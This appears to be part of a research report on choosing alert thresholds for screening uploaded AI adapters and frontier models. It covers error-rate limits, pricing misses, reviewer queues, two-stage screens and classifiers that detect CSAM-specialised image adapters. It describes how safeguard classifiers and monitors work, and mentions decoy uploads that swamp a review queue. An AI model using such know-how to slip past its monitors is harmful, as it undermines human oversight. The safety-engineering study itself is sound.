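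Another approach, named after the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, is to limit the rate of one error and then reduce the other as far as possible. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives 5% as a typical limit. Limiting false alarms to 5% of benign uploads would put the invented platform's threshold at 1.64 and catch 64 harmful uploads. *How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) describes the reverse, a limit on misses. Limiting misses to 5% of harmful uploads would put the threshold at 0.36, and 36% of benign uploads would cross it.

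A limit of this kind is useful when nobody knows the base rate, because neither error rate depends on it. It can also be the right choice when a law or contract requires a certain recall. But someone still has to decide what the limit should be, and a strict limit on one error rate can make the other very high. *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* (Scurich, John and Burns, 2022) examines how to choose air passengers for quicker screening. With a moderately good risk score, accepting at most 10% of the passengers who should not qualify meant refusing about 60% of those who should. Tightening the limit to 1% meant refusing about 90%.

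*Imbalanced classification* (2020) warns that the true error rate may well be higher than the rate in the sample used to set the threshold, so a threshold that meets the limit on the sample may not meet it in general. The paper describes a method that leaves a margin to keep the true rate within the limit with high probability.

Medical researchers increasingly use net benefit, a measure that accounts for how bad each kind of error is. They divide the number of false alarms by the most they would accept for each true alert, then subtract the result from the number of true alerts. To set that limit, Vickers and colleagues imagine a doctor who would perform at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. Nine of the ten would be needless, so the doctor regards a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy. They then calculate net benefit for a range of such preferences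 and compare it with the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. The table shows the results of this method for the invented platform.

| Threshold | If a miss is worth 100 reviews | If it is worth 1,000 | If it is worth 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | 28 | 42 | 44 |
| 1.00 | −74 | 68 | 83 |
| −0.15 | −461 | 42 | 93 |
| Review everything | −899 | 0 | 90 |
| Review nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

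A net benefit of 68 is as good as catching 68 harmful uploads with no false alarms. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 reviews, the test is only slightly better than reviewing everything. If the platform thinks the true number is between 100 and 1,000, a threshold of 2.15 is the safer choice because it does reasonably well at both ends of that range.

Rousson and Zumbrunn used net benefit to check Youden's index on records of 4,658 people from a long-running American heart study. The index set the threshold at a 31% predicted risk of dying from coronary disease within 30 years. That threshold worked well for a doctor who would treat patients at about that level of risk. For doctors who would treat at a noticeably different level, it quickly became worse than treating everyone or treating no one, even though the model and its accuracy were the same.

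However, medical cost ratios do not transfer to AI screening. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers sending samples to an expert when the chance of cancer is at least 5%, which implies that a missed cancer is about 19 times as bad as a needless referral. With that ratio, the invented platform would set its threshold at about 3 and catch only 16 of its 100 harmful uploads.

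### Pricing catastrophic harm

Any threshold that leaves some systems unreviewed implies a price for a miss, even though some people object that nobody can price a pandemic or the abuse of a child, and that a rule requiring such a price is useless or even offensive. About one in 2,700 uploads at the platform's original threshold of 0.5 is harmful. By declining to review uploads just below that threshold, the platform acts as though a miss were no worse than about 2,700 needless reviews, or about $136,000 if a review costs $50. Moderators who think this is far too little for the abuse of a child have a reason to lower the threshold, and they can use the price they think is right to work out by how much.

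Kaivanto and Steel call this "reverse engineering" the values in a threshold. They stress that these values would justify the threshold, but that the people who chose it may have had other reasons, such as habit. Scurich and colleagues similarly argue that American aviation security already relies on unstated assumptions about the trade-off, which some of the people affected might reject. Tuberculosis can be up to 17 times as common in American prisons as in the general population, and Kaivanto and Steel observe that using the general threshold in prisons can amount to placing a lower value on prisoners' lives.

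A developer that refuses to put a finite dollar cost on a miss should review every system. That is impossible for a platform with 100,000 uploads a month but feasible for a company that releases four models a year. If a full review costs $1 million and a miss would cost $100 billion, the company should review any model with more than a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful, which probably means all of them.

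The objection is stronger when it concerns what anyone can know. The value that a threshold implies for a miss depends on the base rate. If the platform's base rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, its threshold of 0.5 implies that a miss is worth between 270 and 27,000 reviews. A developer with a handful of past models cannot calculate even a range that wide with much confidence. The expected-cost rule also treats one enormous loss as equal to many small ones with the same total, which a cautious decision-maker may reasonably reject. They can still use the rule if they assign a catastrophic miss a higher cost than its expected damage, though how much higher is a matter of judgement.

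## How does the height of the threshold change the review workload?

A review team can do only a limited number of reviews a month, but the cost rule assumes that the platform can always carry out one more at the same price. A small change in the threshold can send the team far more alerts than it can handle.

### Expected alerts

The expected number of alerts is the number of systems screened, multiplied by the share of them that cross the threshold:

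expected alerts = systems screened × (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When harmful systems are rare, this is roughly the number of systems screened times the false-positive rate. The invented platform, with 100 harmful uploads among 100,000 a month, would have these workloads:

| Threshold | Alerts a month | Harmful uploads caught | Reviews per harmful upload caught |
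|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 98 | 512 |
| 1 | 15,900 | 84 | 189 |
| 2 | 2,320 | 50 | 46 |
| 3 | 150 | 16 | 9 |

Raising the threshold from 0 to 1 saves about 34,000 reviews and misses 14 more harmful uploads. Raising it from 2 to 3 saves only about 2,200 reviews and misses 34 more.

These figures depend on the bell-shaped scores that the example assumes. Pereira, Dodhia and colleagues (2020), in *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material*, tested a real classifier that looks for signs of child abuse material in file names and folder locations. They ran it on more than 73,000 harmless Linux file paths from public web pages. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 24% of them, or about 17,500. At 0.95, it flagged about 0.1%, or roughly 70. They expected recall to remain good at high thresholds, but these files were all harmless, so the test could not show how many harmful files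 the higher threshold would miss.

The same threshold of 0.5 flagged only 3% of the Windows paths. A platform's workload could likewise jump when uploaders switch to a new base model or file format, even if the number of malicious uploaders doesn't increase.

Screening for several harms at once also adds to the workload. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, found that seven detectors, each allowed to flag 10% of benign cases, together sent 47% of cases to review. Independent errors would have sent 52%, so the overlap in their errors saved little work. The benchmark therefore applies its limit on false alarms to the combined score. If the invented platform ran seven independent screens, each with a threshold of 2, it would have about 14,900 false alarms a month, compared with 2,270 from one screen.

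### The extra alerts from a slightly lower threshold

Lowering the platform's threshold from 2.0 to 1.9 raises the number of alerts from 2,323 to 2,923 a month. Only four of the 600 extra alerts concern harmful uploads, so catching each one takes an average of 150 reviews, compared with 46 at the old threshold. Under the cost rule, the change is worthwhile if missing a harmful upload is at least as bad as about 150 needless reviews.

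When the threshold is already low, lowering it by the same amount takes many more reviews for each additional harmful upload caught. Going from 0.1 to 0 adds about 4,000 alerts a month and catches less than one more harmful upload, or about 6,700 reviews per additional catch.

Suppose the platform's team can review 2,400 alerts a month. At a threshold of 2.0, the team can keep up, with room for 77 more a month. At 1.9, the backlog grows by about 520 alerts a month. After six months, more than 3,100 alerts are waiting, and a new one waits more than five weeks for review.

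The team also finds fewer harmful uploads with the lower threshold. If reviewers take alerts in the order they arrive, their 2,400 monthly reviews include about 44 harmful uploads, compared with 50 when the threshold was 2.0. Ten more harmful uploads join the backlog. If the platform publishes uploads before reviewing them, people can download those ten for weeks. If it holds uploads until someone has reviewed them, nearly 2,900 benign uploaders a month face the same delay.

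Reviewers could avoid this by taking the highest scores first. They would then find about 51 harmful uploads a month but would never reach most of the alerts that score below 1.99, so 1.99 would in effect be the platform's threshold, whatever the official threshold was.

*PixSim* (2026), which simulates instant-payment fraud and a team of six analysts, shows the same limit. When the simulated fraud rose to five times the reported rate, one policy designed to account for capacity raised 1,405 alerts a day against a cap of 900. Its expiry rate, a measure of alerts that lapse in the queue, was 56%. Every policy in the simulation caught only 9–16% of the fraud before the payments settled. The simulation did not test whether a larger team would have coped.

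*Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a similar problem at banks. When a fixed threshold is too low for current conditions, banks may drop alerts about real fraud, and the dropped alerts can exceed 30% of capacity. The paper bases this figure on experience and gives no supporting data. It recommends moving the threshold as conditions change, because capacity can vary from hour to hour.

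### Why delays grow before the team reaches capacity

A team that can just keep up on average will still have long delays, because alerts arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot use the idle time from a quiet hour in a busy one. If they have little time to spare, they will still be clearing one burst of alerts when the next arrives.

The simplest model of a queue assumes that alerts arrive at random and that review times vary widely. It treats the whole team as one fast reviewer. If utilisation is the number of alerts divided by the number the team can handle, then

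average wait = average review time × utilisation ÷ (1 − utilisation)

At 50% utilisation, an alert waits for the length of one review on average. At 90% it waits for nine, and at 99% for 99. A team that works around the clock and handles 2,400 alerts in a 30-day month finishes one every 18 minutes, which gives these waits:

| Threshold | Alerts a month | Utilisation | Average wait | Harmful uploads caught |
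|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1,431 | 60% | 27 minutes | 42 |
| 2.1 | 1,831 | 76% | 58 minutes | 46 |
| 2.0 | 2,323 | 97% | 9 hours | 50 |
| 1.99 | 2,378 | 99% | 32 hours | 50 |

Lowering the threshold from 2.1 to 2.0 catches four more harmful uploads and makes the average wait nine times as long. Lowering it further to 1.99 more than triples that wait and catches less than one additional harmful upload.

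The waits depend on the model's assumptions. The average wait would be half as long if every review took exactly 18 minutes, and longer if uploads came in waves, for example after the release of a popular base model.

At a threshold of 2.0, the lack of spare review capacity is a more serious problem than a nine-hour delay, which may not matter much to a hobbyist. A rise in uploads of just over 3% would use up the remaining capacity. A fivefold rise in harmful uploads would also use it up, even though it would add only about 190 alerts.

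A developer of general-purpose models can face long delays even with only a few alerts a year. Suppose a full review occupies its specialists for ten weeks and three models cross the threshold in a year. The specialists are busy for only 30 weeks, but if two of the models are ready in the same month, the second may wait most of ten weeks for its review to start. Alerts may well cluster like this, since related models tend to cross a threshold together.

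### Reviewing only the highest scores

A platform can keep its workload constant by reviewing a fixed number of the highest scores, known as a top-k rule. Fraud researchers often use a percentage instead, which lets the workload grow with the number of transactions. *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026), for example, evaluates its models on the top 0.1% to 5% of transactions.

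Such a rule makes good use of a limited team because, if higher scores always mean a higher chance of harm, the 2,400 highest-scoring uploads can be expected to contain at least as many harmful ones as any other 2,400. In an ordinary month, the invented platform's cutoff would be about 1.99, and the team would review 51 of the 100 harmful uploads.

Problems arise when the number of uploads changes. Suppose twice as many people visit the site one month, so harmful and benign uploads both double. The cutoff rises to 2.27, and missed harmful uploads rise from 49 to 121. An adapter that scores 2.1 would go to review in an ordinary month but not in this one, even though it is just as likely to be harmful. Neither the base rate nor the costs have changed, so the cost rule gives no reason to raise the threshold.

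If only benign uploads double, a higher threshold is easier to justify because harmful uploads are a smaller share of the total. The cost rule would also raise the threshold in this case, by about 0.35. The top-k rule raises it slightly less, to 2.26, and the team sees 40 harmful uploads instead of 51. But the top-k rule makes nearly the same change in both cases, because it responds to the number of uploads regardless of how many are harmful.

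Uploaders could also exploit the rule by submitting harmless files designed to score highly. If someone submitted 1,000 of these, the team could review only 1,400 other files and would see about 42 harmful uploads.

Some teams fix precision instead of the number of reviews. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) considers both a limit on alerts per 10,000 transactions and a rule that about 90% of alerts must be correct, but reports mainly on the precision rule. About 0.12% of its test transactions were positive, close to the invented platform's base rate. Under the precision rule, one model raised fewer than one alert per 10,000 transactions and caught only 3.3% of the positive cases, while another caught 0.35%. To reach 90% precision, the invented platform would need a threshold of about 5.3, and it would catch roughly one harmful upload every two years.

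A top-k rule can also hide a shortage of staff, because the queue is empty at the end of every month. By stopping at 2,400 reviews, the platform acts as though a miss were only about 140 times as bad as a needless review. If its managers believe that a miss is 1,000 times as bad, they should set the threshold at 1.0, and they need six to seven times as many reviewers unless another test can shorten the queue. Even without more reviewers, they could set the threshold at 1.0, have reviewers start with the highest scores, and measure the shortage by counting the alerts that nobody reaches.

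### How rarity and workload affect reviewers

These calculations assume that reviewers recognise harm equally well however many benign systems they see, but experiments on visual search suggest that people miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in images of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did and 30% when one in 100 did. Each image stayed on the screen until they answered, but when tools were rare, they decided much faster that an image contained none.

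Some of the misses may have been hasty key presses. In another experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught their mistakes. But Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained airport staff miss rare targets too, as untrained volunteers do. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on a hospital study, describes how researchers added 50 scans with cancer and 50 without to a screening service's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic.

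Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) explain in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that rarity mainly changes how much evidence people require before they report a target, and has less effect on how well they can tell targets from other objects. Reviewers therefore have a threshold of their own, which can rise as harmful cases become rarer.

When harmful cases are rare, reviewers may not miss a larger share of them if they never learn whether they were right. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, with the T present in either 80% or 20% of displays. The 106 participants who were told after each answer whether it was correct missed more targets in the 20% condition. Among the 98 who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms. This was a conference presentation,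 and even in the 20% condition, targets were far more common than harmful uploads are on a platform.

Moderators are usually between Cox's two groups. They seldom learn about the harmful uploads they approved, but they hear from uploaders whose work they wrongly removed. That could make them too reluctant to remove uploads, although none of these experiments tested such one-sided feedback. Judging an adapter also differs from spotting a tool in a picture, since a moderator may spend several minutes on each adapter and can check the uploader's other files. The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the laboratory percentages are at best a rough guide.

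Even at the laboratory rates, lowering the threshold would help moderators recognise more harmful uploads. About 10% of alerts are correct at a threshold of 3, and about 2% at a threshold of 2. If moderators missed 16% of the harmful uploads they saw at a threshold of 3 and 30% at a threshold of 2, they would recognise 13 a month at the higher threshold and 35 at the lower one. At a threshold of 1, they would recognise fewer than 35 only if they missed more than 58% of the harmful uploads they saw.

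The number of alerts may matter separately from their rarity. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, whose software showed them about 1.27 million reminders over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one per patient visit, and 10% less likely for every five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no difference. They also did not steadily lose interest in new reminders. Of six that the researchers followed over time, only the one for flu vaccination, which is seasonal, showed an early peak and then a decline.

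These results partly support Axelsson's fear about frequent false alarms. However, Ancker and colleagues could not check which reminders were useful, so they used repetition as a substitute measure. Clinicians were probably right to refuse many of the reminders, and those who received more may have differed in other ways. Unlike moderators, the clinicians were also treating patients when the reminders appeared. The finding about repetition probably applies best to moderation. Uploaders often submit several versions of the same adapter, which a platform could show to a moderator as one case.

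AI models can do some of the reviewing, but they may also create work. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested how well ten language models could find employees who posed a security threat in 51 days of simulated company records. Each model first escalated suspicious employees for investigation and then gave a verdict on each of them. In the main test, DeepSeek v3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B both identified the two threats and accused one innocent employee, each for an F1 score of 0.80. But DeepSeek had escalated three people and Llama had escalated 41. If human investigators had handled the escalations, Llama would have given them almost 14 times as many cases. In records from before the threats began, DeepSeek flagged one of 48 innocent employees and Llama flagged 39.

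Flynt also found that a stricter rule for escalation can exclude a kind of threat. The models escalated an employee only after two suspicious signs, so they could not catch a careless developer whose only mistake was leaving a password in shared code. Flynt needed a separate scan for such cases.

The benchmark had no human reviewers, so it provides no evidence about reviewer fatigue. It also used one simulated company with three planted threats, and models might rank differently at other companies. The gap between 3 and 41 still matters for any platform that uses an AI model to sort its alerts, because a score based only on final verdicts would not show it.

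## When is a second test better than a higher threshold?

If a platform gets more alerts than its reviewers can handle, it can raise the threshold or run a second test on the uploads that crossed it. Raising the threshold moves the platform along the same ROC curve, so it misses more harmful uploads as it reduces false alarms. A second test adds evidence, which can remove most of the false alarms and few of the harmful uploads.

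*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a report by the US National Research Council, examines this choice for lie-detector tests of government staff. In one example, 20 of 10,000 employees are serious security violators. Even with a more accurate test than the polygraph, a threshold that catches 16 of them also flags about 1,600 loyal employees. Several agencies seem to have avoided so many false alarms by setting thresholds that few people crossed. At the Defense Department, about 3% of 8,784 examinations produced a significant response or useful information. The Council concluded that most serious threats would pass a test with such a threshold.

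### Two stages on the invented platform

At a threshold of 0.5, 93 harmful and 30,823 benign uploads trigger alerts. Suppose the platform runs a second test on all of these, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and sends reviewers only the uploads that both tests flag. If the two tests make errors independently, 95% of the harmful uploads and 5% of the benign ones remain.

| Screening method | Alerts a month | Harmful uploads caught | Reviews per harmful upload caught |
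|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | 30,916 | 93 | 331 |
| Threshold of 0.5, then the second test | 1,630 | 89 | 18 |
| Threshold of 2.15 | 1,620 | 44 | 37 |
| Second test on every upload | 5,090 | 95 | 54 |

For the same amount of reviewing, the two-stage screen catches twice as many harmful uploads as a higher threshold does. To catch 89 harmful uploads with the first test alone, the platform would need a threshold of about 0.8, and reviewers would get about 21,400 false alarms. *Agentic Security* (2026) explains the gain with likelihood ratios, which multiply when the tests' errors are independent. A flag from the first test multiplies the odds of harm by 3 and a flag from the second by 19, raising them from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 18.

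The second test has to run on 30,916 uploads a month, so its cost matters. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 needless reviews, the best single threshold, 1.0, results in false alarms and misses as bad as about 31,700 needless reviews. The two-stage screen reduces that to 12,900 but adds the cost of the second tests, so it is better if each second test costs less than about 0.6 times as much as a review. If a miss is only as bad as 100 needless reviews, each second test must cost less than about a seventh as much as a review.

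A second test that uses few resources also justifies lowering the threshold for the first. If the second test takes a tenth of the resources of a review, the best first threshold falls from 1.0 to about 0.1. Reviewers would then receive about 2,390 alerts a month, just within their capacity of 2,400, and would see 92 harmful uploads, compared with 51 using the first test alone.

The clearest cases can also skip the second test. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a screen with two thresholds, in which an expensive language model judges only the cases that score between them. If the invented platform sent uploads that score above 3 straight to reviewers, each month it would add about 130 false alarms and catch slightly less than one harmful upload that the second test would have missed.

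*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage screen that checks conversations with Anthropic's models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier reads every conversation and passes about 10% to a larger one that takes three times as much computing to run. Paid testers found serious weaknesses at about the same rate per query as in an earlier single-stage version. The new version uses 5.4 times less computing, but a more efficient large classifier would have cut computing threefold without a first stage. The small classifier accounts for 77% of the computing that remains, because it reads every conversation.

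### When the first test loses too much

A second test cannot catch a harmful upload that the first test has cleared. *WebOverlay* (2026) tried to save money when looking for pop-ups that cover web pages by using a cheap detector to choose which pages to send to the main model. To keep 95% of the pop-ups, the detector had to send 89% of the pages. When it sent 47%, it missed 31% of the pop-ups. The paper recommends running the main model on every page, except when traffic peaks make that impossible.

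A first test can also fail on one kind of threat. In *Escalate or Close* (2026), a language model flagged 99% of attacks that try to reach files outside a website's public folders, a family absent from the model's training data. When a simple text classifier chose which fifth of the traffic the model would see, the figure fell to 19%. With a set of rules as the first stage instead, it was 97%. But this combination flagged only 29% of attacks that get around a login, because the rules gave 80% of them a score of zero. A platform should therefore measure the first test's recall separately for each kind of harmful upload it knows about.

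Sometimes no good second test exists. The National Research Council knew of none that could follow the polygraph, so agencies had to investigate everyone who failed or choose a threshold that most spies would pass. A developer testing for biological risk has a similar problem because the natural follow-up to a written exam, a laboratory trial, takes far longer. Such a trial is easier to justify for four models a year than for thousands of uploads.

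### When two tests make the same mistakes

The low number of false alarms in the two-stage example depends on the second test doing as well on uploads that the first test has flagged as on other uploads. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, gives a formula that allows for shared errors. For benign uploads, it is

share flagged by both tests = first false-positive rate × second false-positive rate + covariance

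The covariance is zero if the errors are independent and positive if they tend to coincide. On the platform, the second test flags 5% of all benign uploads, or 4,995. If all of these also crossed the first threshold, reviewers would get 4,995 false alarms instead of 1,541.

The result can be even worse if the 5% false-positive rate was measured on easy benign files. If the second test actually flags 40% of the first test's false alarms, about 12,300 false alarms remain, and the second test's likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 2.4. The platform still catches 89 harmful uploads, but a single threshold of 1.16 would catch 80 with the same number of reviews.

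Medical data show how much the false positives of two tests can overlap. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) includes data on 1,309 patients with symptoms who had the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 without cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors had been independent, about 11 patients would have had two false positives, but 63 did. Requiring two positive results would have roughly halved the false positives, but it would have missed two of the ten cancers instead of one.

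Shared errors on harmful uploads are less of a problem in a two-stage screen. The second test misses about five of the 100 harmful uploads, but if the first test has already missed those five, the platform still catches 93 instead of 89.

Two tests tend to share errors when they respond to the same feature. An adapter trained on lawful adult content might trigger both a classifier that reads its weights and another that examines its sample pictures, because both respond to nudity. Written virology exams reward general knowledge, so a strong general-purpose model may pass two of them without being able to help anyone in a laboratory. *Agentic Security* gives the example of two language models from the same family with different prompts. If the second always repeats the first one's mistakes, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no information. The paper recommends a second test that comes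 from a different provider, uses a different type of evidence, or applies a rule that checks something the first model cannot fake.

A platform can check whether two tests flag the same benign uploads by running the second test on a sample of the first test's confirmed false alarms. If the tests' errors were independent, the second test would flag about 15 of 300 such uploads, or 5%, the same rate as for benign uploads in general. If it flagged about 120, or 40%, the errors would overlap substantially.

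### Combining two signals

If both tests give scores, the platform can add them up instead of requiring both to cross a threshold. Suppose the second test separates harmful from benign uploads as well as the first, and its errors are independent. At 1,541 false alarms a month, the first test alone catches 44 harmful uploads, requiring a high score on both catches 64, and setting one threshold for the sum catches 75. The sum catches more because a very high score on one test can make up for a middling score on the other. But it is more expensive, because both tests have to run on every upload.

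Requiring two signals can miss a whole type of threat, like the careless developer in Flynt's simulation who gave only one sign of trouble. Alerting when either test is positive avoids this but adds false alarms. With the original second test and a threshold of 0.5 on the first test, this rule would catch nearly all 100 harmful uploads and flag about 34,300 benign ones.

Cunningham and colleagues combined two classifiers in a later version of their screen. One was a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it generates text, and the other was a separate classifier that uses the text itself. The complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier design. Other parts of the system had also changed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of combining signals. Researchers have also combined signals from an image adapter's weights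 with signals from its effect on a model's activity.

Deciding how much weight to give each signal takes many confirmed cases. The National Research Council notes that medical studies of this kind usually have at least several hundred people in each group, and that the number of possible combinations grows exponentially as signals are added. Ten signals with three levels each have 59,049 combinations. Platforms with few confirmed harmful adapters can probably combine only two or three signals reliably.

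### Comparing a system with existing tools

A general-purpose model may cross a capability alert threshold and still add little to what an attacker can already do. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline, such as a search engine or the models already available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers marginal risk heightened when a model offers more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools.

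Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared them with existing models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). These versions scored below OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" capability level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might slightly increase biological capability but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to the decision to release it.

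Whether a second test is better than a higher threshold depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline of technology from before modern AI with one that includes the riskiest models already available. If the baseline includes existing models, each new model can look safe while the total risk grows. For example, if a developer accepts any model that adds no more than 5% to existing risk, and each model then becomes part of the baseline, ten releases can raise the risk by 63%, an increase that a fixed baseline would reveal.

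Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of 13 companies with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. They warn that a company may overestimate a rival's capabilities or underestimate its safeguards. Some harms also increase with the number of users, even if an equally risky model already exists. The baseline can also change after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that companies can withdraw closed models but not published weights. An open model that adds no risk today could therefore add a great deal if its closed equivalent were withdrawn.

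Carefully comparing a model against a baseline without AI takes a lot of work. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates each step of an attack without AI from historical frequencies and case studies, then has at least one specialist review the whole scenario. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

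Marginal risk is a poor filter for harmful specialisation. A platform that forbids adapters trained on child abuse material has no reason to accept one just because a similar one is available elsewhere.

### Access and declared purpose

Knowing who will use a system can distinguish cases with the same score. CSIS recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without a model, because these users start with different skills and resources. A model that explains a laboratory technique may give little help to a novice with no laboratory but more to a group that has one.

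On the invented platform, suppose that accounts less than a week old submit half of the harmful uploads but only a tenth of the benign ones. If account age is otherwise unrelated to the scores and missing a harmful upload is as bad as 1,000 reviews, the best threshold is about 0.2 for new accounts and 1.3 for older ones. These thresholds produce about 13,000 false alarms and catch 86 harmful uploads, while a single threshold of 1.0 produces 15,900 and catches 84. Checking an account's age takes almost no effort. However, the platform would review 42% of benign uploads from new accounts and only 10% from older ones, and a determined uploader could avoid the lower threshold by waiting a week.

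A declared purpose is weaker evidence, because a harmful user can claim to be a researcher. Verifying the claim makes it more informative but takes staff time and may exclude legitimate users who have no institutional affiliation. Even an honest developer's description is incomplete. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that decision-makers must look beyond intended uses, but that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

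### Graded responses

A tester can also use several thresholds, each with its own response. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes categories of expected harm, with safeguards and other responses specified in advance for each. Developers' tiered capability levels work similarly.

Mild responses justify low thresholds. Suppose the platform can limit an upload's downloads, which prevents 40% of the harm if the upload is harmful and is a twentieth as bad as a review if it is benign. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 reviews and a review prevents all the harm, the platform should limit uploads that score between about 0 and 1.2 and review those that score higher. Needless reviews then fall from 15,900 to about 10,900 a month, and the total loss from misses, reviews and restrictions falls by about 15%.

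But reviewers would see 78 harmful uploads instead of 84. Another 20 would stay on the site with limited downloads, and some people would still obtain them. The restrictions would also affect about 40,600 benign uploads. Unless someone examined a sample of the restricted uploads, the platform would not learn how many were harmful or whether the limits worked.

Developers that keep control of their models can give different users different levels of access. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that it would make Astra widely available but initially give only a group of testers access to the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, and that it planned to extend this access to defenders later. This lets ordinary users benefit from a model whose test scores justify an alert, but it relies on the safeguards in the general version and the company's checks on users.

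## What have trials on fine-tuned image models found?

Websites that host image models want to find adapters that specialise a base model in generating child sexual abuse material. They cannot check an adapter by generating pictures with it, so in 2026 two groups of researchers tested classifiers that examine the adapter itself. One group's classifier caught all 126 harmful adapters in its trial. The other group tested only on harmless substitutes. Neither group measured how often a screen for abuse would flag lawful adapters that depict children.

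### Why platforms cannot check by generating images

Testers usually assess an image model by prompting it and looking at the results. The American ban described earlier rules this out for CSAM, and testing this way is also a crime in Britain, even if the tester wants to prevent harm. Kale and colleagues note that American reporting hotlines may still hold existing material and help others build detectors.

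Reviewers who see CSAM also risk trauma, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) add in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* that generating a new image itself victimises someone again. The testing is also slow, because a tester has to find the right prompts for each adapter and then have someone review the images.

Most platforms therefore act only after somebody reports a model. Some compare uploads with lists of known harmful models, which cannot identify new ones.

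The amount of abuse material is growing. The American clearinghouse for CSAM reports received 4,700 about AI-generated material in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, according to Suriyakumar and colleagues. IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026) puts the 2025 figure at more than 400,000. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, confirmed 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. Better detection and reporting may explain some of the increase. These are counts of reports and images, so a platform can't use them to estimate what share of its uploaded adapters are harmful.

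### The benign adapters that look most like harmful ones

An adapter that imitates watercolour landscapes has little in common with one made for CSAM. The hard negatives are adapters that share one of the CSAM adapter's two main features, either sexual content (adapters for lawful adult material) or the depiction of children (adapters for lawful pictures such as storybook illustrations or family portraits).

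A classifier that only recognised nudity would flag the adult-content adapters, and one that only recognised children would flag the storybook illustrations. A trial therefore needs to report a separate false-positive rate for each group, since the average could be low only because the classifier rarely flags landscapes.

Uploaders' labels are not much help in sorting these groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that many adapters labelled as safe for general audiences are specialised in adult content.

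### How the MIT, Boston University and Thorn trial worked

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organisation Thorn, published the trial of their method, Gaussian probing, in April 2026. Image models make a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in steps. The researchers load an adapter into its base model, feed in random noise without a prompt, and record the activity of certain internal layers over 30 steps, without ever converting the result into a picture. They average the recordings over many noise samples, and a simple classifier uses the averages to label the adapter as ordinary, adult-content or CSAM-specialised.

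The trial used 512 noise samples per adapter for two of its three base models. At 30 steps per sample, that is 15,360 passes through the model, about as much computation as generating 512 pictures. A platform with 100,000 adapter uploads a month would need about 1.5 billion passes a month.

The researchers first tested the method on adapters they had trained themselves, 1,000 on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult content, with randomly chosen training settings. The classifier separated the two kinds almost perfectly. The researchers regard this result as an upper limit on accuracy, because real adapters vary in many ways that the experiment controlled. The method still did well on datasets left out of its training.

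They also tested whether the classifier responds to content. If it does, it should not be able to distinguish adapters trained on two different collections of ordinary pictures. On two of the three base models, it did little better than chance. A rival classifier that used the adapters' raw weights could often tell the collections apart, so it had partly learned to recognise where the pictures came from. Arp and colleagues found the same fault in malware detectors that recognised which app store an app came from.

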